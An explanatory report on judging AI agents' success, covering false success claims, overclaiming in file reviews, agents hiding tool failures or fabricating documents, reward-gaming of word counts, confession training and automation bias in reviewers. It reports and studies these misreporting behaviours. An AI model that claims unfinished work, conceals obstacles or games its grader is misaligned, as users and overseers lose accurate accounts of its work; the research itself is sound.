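# Judging whether an AI system met its objectives: self-reports, benchmarks, user feedback and full review

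## What it means for an AI system to meet its objectives

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, databases or a web browser. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and deal with customers. When an agent stops work, it usually writes a closing message, in which it usually reports that the task is done. Judging whether the task is done means comparing a clear idea of the objective with a trustworthy account of what happened, and either can be missing.

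### One cancellation, four endings

In an invented example, a customer writes to an airline asking it to cancel a booking for Friday and refund the fare. An AI agent handles the message. It can change bookings, issue refunds and write to the customer. The airline's policy for the agent requires it, among other things, to confirm a customer's identity before returning any money. The agent cancels the booking in all four versions below, but what else happens varies.

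| Version | Claim | End state | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Refund made | Refund made | Identity confirmed |
| False success | Refund made | No refund | Identity confirmed, customer misinformed |
| Admitted failure | Refund did not go through | No refund | Identity confirmed |
| Corrupt success | Refund made | Refund made | No identity check, against policy |

The claim is the agent's self-report. The end state is what the booking and payment systems record once the agent has stopped, and conduct is what the agent did to get there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, where an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

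*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. False successes accounted for roughly half of all failures in some simulated customer-service tests. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move through simulated physical spaces, describes the opposite mismatch, in which models reached the goal but kept moving and never reported it.

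The payment system is left in the same state whether an AI system admits that it failed or falsely reports success, so a check of the end state alone scores the two equally. The difference matters to the customer, who can call that afternoon if she is told about the failure but otherwise finds out from her bank statement weeks later.

The database also looks the same whether or not the agent broke rules to reach the correct result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reached by violating mandatory constraints. It adds that scores based on task success also miss cases where the database is correct but the user has been misinformed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) likewise distinguishes between whether a task ended correctly and whether the agent followed the rules along the way. If an airline's agent skips the identity check, it does no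 damage when the person writing is the passenger, but when that person has a stolen booking reference, the airline pays a thief and the agent still gets a perfect score.

### Stated and intended objectives

A stated objective, such as the customer's message, is the goal as someone wrote it in an instruction, a test or a contract. The intended objective is what that person wanted, including the conditions they left unsaid. The customer did not write "leave my return flight alone" or "keep my daughter's seat", but she would be furious to lose either.

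People leave such conditions out because they cannot list them all. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising AI systems, distinguishes two scoring functions. One measures how well a system meets the objective its developers wrote down. The other measures how well it satisfies what they meant, and nobody can fully specify that function because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave edge cases implicit. The written score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose true objective is to "drive safely and comfortably". Engineers have to train the car on something they can measure, and it can improve on that measure while driving less safely or comfortably.

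The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Agents have more opportunity to appear successful without doing what was intended, because they can find shortcuts while they work. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow the literal wording of a request while violating its intent.

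An agent can also miss the stated objective but better serve the intended one. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in a simulated customer-service test. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, got the user a better result. The airline might have preferred that the loophole go unused. When an agent deals with customers on a company's behalf, the intentions of at least two parties, the company and the customer, always count.

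*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that nobody can see intentions directly, and that the word "intention" may refer to the explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. It recommends that assessors fix the target beforehand instead of reconstructing it from the outcome. With hindsight, they can match almost any result to something that somebody might have wanted. This rule counts the loophole booking as a failure, a drawback that seems acceptable to me only if the evaluator then revises the task so that the written goal covers the case next time.

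Anthropic suggests that a written goal is clear enough if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed.

### Outputs, outcomes and wider effects

People who evaluate foreign aid have for decades distinguished what a programme produces from what it changes. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines outputs as the products and services that result from an intervention and are within the control of the team carrying it out. Outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs. ActivityInfo's *Leveraging the OECD/DAC criteria for impact evaluation; from principles to practice* (2024) describes impact as the broader consequences, positive or negative, intended or unintended.

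In the airline example, the output is a cancelled booking, a refund instruction and a message. The outcome is that the customer has her money back and someone else can buy the seat. The wider effects might include a smaller call centre, or a rise in fraud once people learn that the agent skips identity checks.

INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) warns that people interpret these three terms inconsistently, even in organisations that define them clearly, and that the line between outcome and impact is largely a matter of judgment. AI researchers also use "outcome" differently. Anthropic, for example, uses it for the final state of the test environment, such as the reservation in the database, which an aid evaluator might well call an output. "End state" is a safer term for this.

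Research on agents has focused more on technical performance than on the effects that follow from it. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to 2025. Technical measures such as task success and speed appeared in 83% of the papers. Human-centered measures such as trust and usability appeared in 30%, as did economic measures. Only 5% tracked anything over time. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent what companies measure in private. The omissions still matter, because even a few sentences of output can have legal consequences. In one case they cite, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the company's AI assistant gave a customer incorrect fare guidance.

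### Ground truth

An evaluator tests a claim against ground truth, which is the best available record of what happened, obtained independently of the system's own account. For the refund, it is the payment ledger. Independence matters even when the evidence looks official. Anthropic describes a test of web-browsing agents that checks the shop's underlying records to confirm an order exists, because a confirmation page may appear even when there is no order.

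Many tasks have no definitive record of the correct answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) examines software that identifies plasma cells in images of bone marrow, a step in diagnosing the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The World Health Organization's criteria require that at least 10% of the cells be clonal plasma cells, meaning they descend from a single cell. But plasma cells range from normal-looking to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently, often enough to change the diagnosis in some cases. Developers treat labels from such specialists as the truth when they score the software.

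How developers combine those labels also matters. If one specialist labels every image, the software learns that specialist's habits. If several specialists decide by majority vote, the record no longer shows which cells were borderline. An accuracy of 94% then means that the software agrees with a particular consensus 94% of the time, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that it is right about the patient that often. Gitau recommends publishing how far the labellers agreed, and describes "soft" labels that record a spread of probabilities instead of a single answer.

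When agents write research reports, experts may likewise disagree on whether a summary is comprehensive. If an AI system and its grader disagree about such work, that alone does not show which of them is wrong.

### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt passes. Graders make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed task that the grader passes, and a false negative is a successful task that it fails. (The labels depend on what one is looking for. For a spam filter, "positive" means spam.)

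How far a verdict can be trusted depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tasks that succeed. Suppose a grader passes 90% of the refunds that went through and fails 80% of those that did not. Here are its verdicts on 100 requests, first for a reliable agent and then for a poor one.

| | 90 of 100 succeed | 20 of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 81 | 18 |
| Successes failed (false negatives) | 9 | 2 |
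| Failures passed (false positives) | 2 | 16 |
| Failures caught | 8 | 64 |

With the same grader, 2 of the 83 passes are wrong for the reliable agent, compared with 16 of 34 for the poor one. The pattern reverses for failing verdicts, where 9 of 17 are wrong for the reliable agent and 2 of 66 for the poor one.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this. The grader judges 89 of the reliable agent's 100 tasks correctly. An agent that reported success every time would be correct on 90 but reveal none of the failures. Gitau describes the same problem in medicine, where plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of a sample and software can score well by identifying the common cells correctly while missing the ones that decide the diagnosis.

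### Why the right measure depends on the use

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a report from the American research organisation RAND, considers a setting with a lot of data and few people to read it. It distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does its narrowly defined task, from effectiveness, which is whether the system achieves the underlying goal. For a self-driving car, performance concerns how often the vision system recognises a stop sign, and effectiveness how often the car fails to stop at one.

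Their worked example is hypothetical. An analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time to look at 100. Choosing at random, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. Two AI systems could help by marking the images worth viewing:

- The first system is 98% accurate. It marks 62% of the useful images and wrongly marks 2% of the rest. That comes to about 206 marked images, of which 6 are useful, so an analyst who views 100 of them finds about 3.
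- The second system is 99% accurate. It marks only 10% of the useful images and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. That comes to about 101 marked images, of which 1 is useful, so the analyst finds about 1.

The less accurate system is three times as useful. A system that marked no images would be 99.9% accurate but useless. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. It treats every image as either useful or useless and assumes that the analyst picks at random among the marked ones. But one such case is enough to show that higher accuracy does not guarantee a more useful system. For other pairs of systems, the better choice can change with the number of images the analyst has time to view, so effectiveness depends partly on the workplace.

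The harms from the two errors may not be measurable in the same unit. A false alarm from a missile warning system disrupts a base's normal work for some hours, while a missed attack kills people. The airline's stakes are lower, but its choice of measure still depends on the decision it faces. If it wants to know which refunds its staff should recheck, it should worry most about false positives, because nobody will look again at a task that has passed. If it is choosing between two agents, it needs to compare how many refunds each one actually completes, and a grader that is equally harsh on both may be good enough.

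An AI system that matches human performance can also create new problems. Ish and colleagues imagine one that reviews every intelligence report for objectivity, where human reviewers had checked only a sample. Even at the same error rate, it would wrongly mark down more analysts, and the office that hears their appeals would need more staff.

Sometimes the goal itself can't be measured. US intelligence officials have judged collection programmes partly by how often analysts cite the resulting reports. Ish and colleagues point out that citation counts show whether readers are satisfied, but not whether the country is any safer.

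### The kinds of evidence

An airline could use several kinds of evidence to judge its agent's work. The agent's self-report comes with every task and takes no extra work to collect. Automatic checks compare the booking and payment records with the expected end state, and a benchmark applies such checks to a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. User feedback comes from the people who wanted the refunds, though Anthropic describes it as sparse and self-selected. Human reviewers can weigh things a program cannot, but they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's work, can review far more work than people can. A full review covers the agent's instructions, the log of each step it took, the results, and any unintended effects, such as a return flight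 cancelled along with the outbound one. Developers also publish reports about their own systems, which may rest on any of these methods, but they have an interest in the outcome.

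## What an AI system's own report is worth

The only account many users read of an agent's work is its self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did and whether it succeeded. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, retells a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to go through 80 files one by one, flag problems and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11 of them.

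That story is third-hand, but several research groups have measured the same kind of behaviour, some over thousands of runs. Their results give rough numbers for how far to believe an agent that reports success.

### False successes, overclaims and neighbouring errors

An evaluator finds false successes by comparing the agent's report with the end state. The evaluator also compares the report with the agent's log to find overclaims, which are reports of work that the log shows the agent did not do.

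An agent can make a false success claim and an overclaim separately. Suppose the airline's agent sends a refund instruction, and the payment system acknowledges it but never carries it out. If the agent tells the customer "Your refund has been made", that is a false success, although nothing in the log contradicts it. Now suppose the agent skips the identity check but writes that it confirmed the customer's identity, and the refund still arrives. The agent has overclaimed, even though the task reached the right end state.

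*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overclaiming from two better-known faults of language models, hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, as when a model invents a court case. An overclaim is a report of work that conflicts with tool records already in the text the model is working from, so the model needs no outside knowledge to report accurately. Sycophancy means echoing an opinion the user has expressed, but a user who asks for a review of 80 files hasn't expressed one. A reader can identify an overclaim without guessing at the agent's intentions, by checking whether the reported work took place.

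### How much a claim of success adds

An agent's claim of success is evidence only to the extent that the agent would have been less likely to make it if it hadn't done the work. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, shopping and music, agents finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever state the apps were in, so the entry showed only that the agent had stopped. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", so their entries carried some information, but not much. They still wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a verdict.

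Those runs used older models such as GPT-4o. The same paper has a larger and newer collection of 9,876 conversations by eight models from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agents succeeded in 8,146 conversations and failed in 1,730. A pattern-matching program classified the closing messages of the failures, labeling 616 as false successes, 361 as ambiguous and 753 as honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not do the task or handed the customer to a person. Human readers agreed with the program on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages.

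Bayes' rule turns these counts into the number a reader needs, which is the chance that a task failed given that the agent claimed success:

P(failed | claimed) = P(claimed | failed) × P(failed) ÷ P(claimed)

If the agents claimed success every time they succeeded, they made 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so about 7% of the 8,762 claims were false. Before reading the closing message, a reader should have put the chance of failure at 17.5%, so a claim of success lowered it by more than half. If customers would also have read the 361 ambiguous messages as claims of success, the share of false claims rises to about 11%.

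As with a grader's verdicts, the reliability of an agent's claims of success depends heavily on how often it succeeds. Suppose the agent takes on harder work and completes only 30% of it, while still reporting 36% of its failures as successes. In 1,000 tasks it makes 300 true claims and about 249 false ones, so about 45% of its claims are false, even though it is as candid about its failures as before. Agents may not keep the same rate on harder work. In AppWorld, the share of failures reported as successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest, and a drop like that would slightly offset the effect of the lower completion rate.

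The average also conceals large differences between kinds of work:

| tau2-bench domain | Conversations | Failures | Failures reported as successes | Success claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

(The last column again assumes that agents claimed all their real successes.)

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can independently check whether things are working. A plausible reason for the gap is that a customer whose phone still doesn't work says so before the agent can close the conversation. But telecom is the only domain of this kind, with just 15 false successes, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* offers the explanation as a hypothesis.

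The rate of false success claims varies as much between models as between domains. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking reported 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes it mostly argued that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. A company that wants to know how far to trust its own agent's claims has to measure the rate for that agent on that work. It can't rely on another model to do this by reading the conversations, at least not the AI judges in this study, which also mistook confident closings for success.

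### Reviews of files that nobody opened

The tau2-bench figures cover tasks that ended in failure. Smyth and colleagues studied long, tedious jobs that the agent could have finished, which is closer to Russell's story. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five such jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud infrastructure set-up, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each involves between 100 and 519 files. The files fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so lack of room does not explain why an agent skips some.

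The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each job. Eight were commercial models working in their makers' own software, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, working in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so it could always have answered truthfully.

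The researchers scored coverage generously, counting a file as "touched" if any tool call, even a keyword search, returned a single line unique to that file. When a run missed at least one file, an AI judge received the agent's report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed a complete review. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails, to see what the agents overlooked.

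| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Gap left out | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Complete review claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

67.9% of the runs were incomplete, and in 80.4% of those the report was misleading, either because it made a false claim or because it didn't mention that the work was incomplete. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Stronger models within a family disclosed incomplete work no more often than weaker ones. More than half of the claims of a complete review were false, even assuming that all 366 agents that touched every file made that claim.

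Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim was a poor guide to how much an agent had read.

The false claims also concealed omissions. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, because agents rarely reported a defect without reading the evidence for it. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot, but they had at least warned their readers. Even the group that touched every file, the most thorough in the table, includes some skimming, since 17.8% of its runs read less than half of the lines.

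One possible remedy is to split up the work. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or forbade the use of subagents, which do part of the job and report back to the main agent. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

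Those two changes affect users in opposite ways, and the counts are easier to interpret than the percentages. Misleading reports fell from about 276 to about 183, so a user would see fewer of them. Admissions of a gap fell from about 66 to about 12, so a user whose review was incomplete would almost never learn that from the agent. Delegation may add to the problem because the agent's report can then rely on reports from subagents. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

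These rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large and spread the defects across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the five jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates therefore don't imply that two thirds of all agent work is incomplete. But models sometimes behave better when they detect a test. If that happened here, the rate in ordinary use would be higher than in the experiment.

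### Reports from real software projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports that coding agents wrote in ordinary use. They compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

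A long report counts as "unfaithful" if even one sentence contradicts the record or claims more than the record supports. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, so the 37% figure does not mean that 37% of the work failed. The sample also comes from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, which leaves out most companies.

To see what the errors look like, the researchers collected a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. They sorted these into four categories with eleven subtypes. (A claim can belong to more than one category.)

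| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without having isolated the cause |
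| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

Overstated success takes three forms. In 110 claims, the agent said it had covered everything when a required part was missing. In 71, the software did not work under some condition the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. For example, one agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

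In most of these cases the agent had done real work, but the passing tests and the edits didn't establish what it concluded from them. OverclaimBench's method, which checks whether the reported action took place, would not have flagged the plugin report, because the agent did run a test. To catch an error like that, someone has to ask what the test could show. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector for unfaithful claims to support such checks.

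Errors of this kind take time to sort out. After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than half an hour of agent activity. These figures exclude the time users spent investigating on their own. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other conversations, although broken software would annoy them even if the agent described it honestly. Errors that nobody noticed may do more harm, but the data covers only claims that users challenged.

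### Obstacles that agents leave out

In the studies so far the agents could usually have done what they were asked. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made sure that they couldn't. They gave 11 models 200 simple tasks and sabotaged each one, for instance by disabling the tool that reads files. An honest agent would report the obstacle. On average:

- When the file reader was broken, agents did not report the failure in 62.5% of tasks.
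- When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, they answered anyway, without mentioning the gap, in 76%.
- When the requested file would not open but one with a similar name would, they used the other file and kept quiet about it in 54%.
- When there was no tool for downloading a document, they left this out in 72%.
- When the document to download did not exist, they left that out in 61%. In 45% they wrote a fake document themselves and saved it under the requested name.

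The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that its material was made up, so these figures are conservative. The logs often show that the agent had detected the problem. One agent looking for the dose of a blood thinner recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation.

Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their bosses. Despite the name, their definition requires only that the final report make the task look more successful than the full log does, whatever the motive.

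The instructions account for some of the unreported failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a broken tool. When the researchers dropped the format requirement for three of the models, the rates of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything abnormal worked about as well, lowering the rates for the same three models from 64–83% to 25–50%.

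In a conference presentation of the work, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a test in which the agent had a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. In the download tasks, the agent had a second job to do afterwards, and its report on that job may crowd out any mention of the failed download. Removing the second job somewhat reduced unreported failures.

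### Why agents report success they did not achieve

Smyth and colleagues propose two explanations but don't test either. Both concern training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

One explanation for inaccurate self-reports, called specification gaming, is that graders cannot reliably distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished. A convincing summary then scores as well as a completed job and takes less effort. A report that admits a gap may even score below one that hides it, in which case training discourages candour.

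The alternative, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even with a grader that would catch false reports. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then not have determined whether the model learned to pursue finishing the work or claiming to have finished it. A model that had learned to pursue the claim would look faultless until it met a job so tedious that it claimed to have finished without doing so. Better graders would not prevent this unless the training also included such jobs.

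Experimental evidence supports parts of the specification-gaming account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI deliberately trained with a weak grader, one that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length, and its scores from the weak grader went up while its true accuracy went down. The training had produced small false reports about the model's own work. This task is very different from a security audit, however. For agents, the closest thing to direct evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis of its earlier model o3. The company attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Nobody has yet shown comparable evidence that goal misgeneralisation causes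 overclaiming.

Guo and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. A failed tool usually returns a short line of text such as "file not found", with no penalty and no instruction about what to do next, so the agent may treat the failure as a glitch to work around. The improvement from the failure-reporting tool is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

Cost may contribute too. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon whom Nolan interviewed, suggests that human graders favoured long answers, so developers pushed models to be brief to save money. He thinks models pushed too far do less than users ask. This is an informed opinion, not a finding. It would explain why an agent opens only 11 of 80 files, but not why it reports opening all 80.

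An AI system may sometimes give a false report even without a special incentive to do so. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, it sometimes approved the proof, restated the step in its correct form, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. It seems to have described the familiar version of the proof instead of the one in the file.

### What self-reports are good for

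Admissions of failure deserve much more trust than claims of success. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, had agents control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks such as stacking and handing over objects. An agent ended each attempt by declaring success or failure, and a hidden program checked the physical result without telling the agent. The researchers analysed these declarations in detail for their three strongest set-ups, one using GPT-6 Astra and two using Claude Opus 5. Together they made 225 attempts:

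| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed success | 120 | 27 |
| Agent admitted failure | 2 | 40 |
| No declaration | 4 | 32 |

Of the 42 admissions of failure, 40 were correct, compared with 120 of the 147 claims of success. This difference makes sense if training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, because an agent then has nothing to gain from falsely admitting failure. A company can therefore send admitted failures to its staff without checking them first.

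What it can't do is treat the absence of an admission as good news. The agents admitted 40 of their 99 failures here, 753 of 1,730 in tau2-bench, and 152 of 774 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. (The attempts with no declaration had all run into a limit on time or tool calls, so those agents never got the chance.)

The robot tests also gave some encouraging results. GPT-6 Astra reported 14 of its 20 failures, and only 3 of its 57 success claims were false, compared with 24 of 90 for the two Opus set-ups combined. Part of that difference arose because Astra failed less often, but it was also more likely to report its failures.

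A specific claim can save a reviewer time even if nobody believes it. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents name the version they worked on, the conditions they tested, the record that supports the claim, and what they have not checked. The agent with the plugin could have reported that the plugin passed a start-up test with a stand-in program but had not yet started with the real one, so the user would have known what to try next.

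### Training for honest reports

If training can teach agents to overstate their work, it might also teach them to report it accurately. In OpenAI's main experiment with this idea, a model answers and is then instructed to write a separate report on its answer, called a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit objective the answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

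Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose that on a hard programming task an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession's grader 50% of the time, a true confession earns more reward on average as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. It usually will, because a model that cheated can point to exactly how it did so.

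The word-count experiment supports this. OpenAI used the same weak grader for the confessions as for the answers, and the confessions became more accurate even as the answers became more deceptive. By the end, the confessions disclosed nearly every violation.

A version of GPT-5 Thinking trained by OpenAI broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. As worded, that is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour, so the 4.4% figure should be reported with the rate of misbehaviour.

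OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This limits how well confessions can catch false successes, because an agent that wrongly believes a refund went through doesn't know it has anything to confess. Confessions look more promising for catching overclaims, because the log already shows which files the agent opened.

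The reward for admitting a fault is weaker when the grader would miss the fault anyway. A grader can easily check an admission of a particular shortcut, but it has to review the whole job to check a claim that nothing went wrong. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that reveals misbehaviour but does not prevent it.

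OpenAI had already tried to reduce false claims like o3's more directly, by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Later tests gave mixed results. In the sabotage experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 was the only model that always reported when a document did not exist, and it never passed off a fake as the real document in those tasks. But it failed to mention a missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks and a broken file reader in 62.5%.

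The GPT-5.6 models came later still, and in OverclaimBench they claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. For the other nine models combined, the misleading share was 75%. These results don't prove that the training failed, because there is no comparison with the same models before the training, and every task in OverclaimBench was possible. A model may well have learned to report that a task is impossible without learning to report that it left a possible task unfinished.

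The GPT-5.6 models made false claims in 48% of incomplete runs, slightly less often than the other models (55%), but they failed to mention the shortfall in 45%, against 21% for the others. Training may have penalised false statements more than silence, although the data cannot show whether it did. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward for avoiding false claims favours saying less. They propose testing a reward on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get full credit as a report.

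## Automation bias in the people who judge AI work

A company that doubts its agent's reports can have people check the work. Those people usually see the agent's answer before they judge it, and the answer can sway them even when the evidence contradicts it. This is automation bias, and it makes failed work more likely to pass.

### What counts as automation bias

The bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the airline's agent skips the identity check and doesn't mention the check in its closing message. A reviewer who has the log but never looks for the check makes an omission error. If the agent instead reports a refund that never happened, and the reviewer passes the task even though she has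 the payment ledger open in another window, she makes a commission error. A reviewer without access to the ledger may reach the same wrong verdict, but she lacks information, so being more sceptical of the agent won't solve her problem.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds that the 80 participants were student volunteers on a basic simulator, and that those with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only the flight instruments.

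A related term, complacency, means poor monitoring, as when an operator with several jobs stops watching the one that the machine seems to handle well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as novices. The difference still matters when fixing a review process, because a complacent reviewer doesn't check the records, while a biased one may check them and explain away what she finds.

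Confirmation bias is broader than automation bias. It is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, wherever the belief came from. A reviewer can form a belief by accepting the AI system's answer, then favour information that supports it.

But trust in a reliable system is often justified. Someone with ten seconds per task who knows that an agent is right 95% of the time does well to accept its answers. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly because it can misdescribe why people err when they use computer support, and so lead to remedies that don't work.

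But an evaluator, unlike a user, is trying to find out how often the agent is right. Trust that helps a user can make her evaluation worthless, because if she passes a doubtful answer on the assumption that the agent is usually correct, her verdict only repeats that assumption.

### Checking an AI system's figures and answers

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables each of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one figure that participants believed an AI system had extracted from it, and they had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect figure.

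They also varied three conditions at random:

- Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth.

Participants who had to type in a correction missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had any clear effect.

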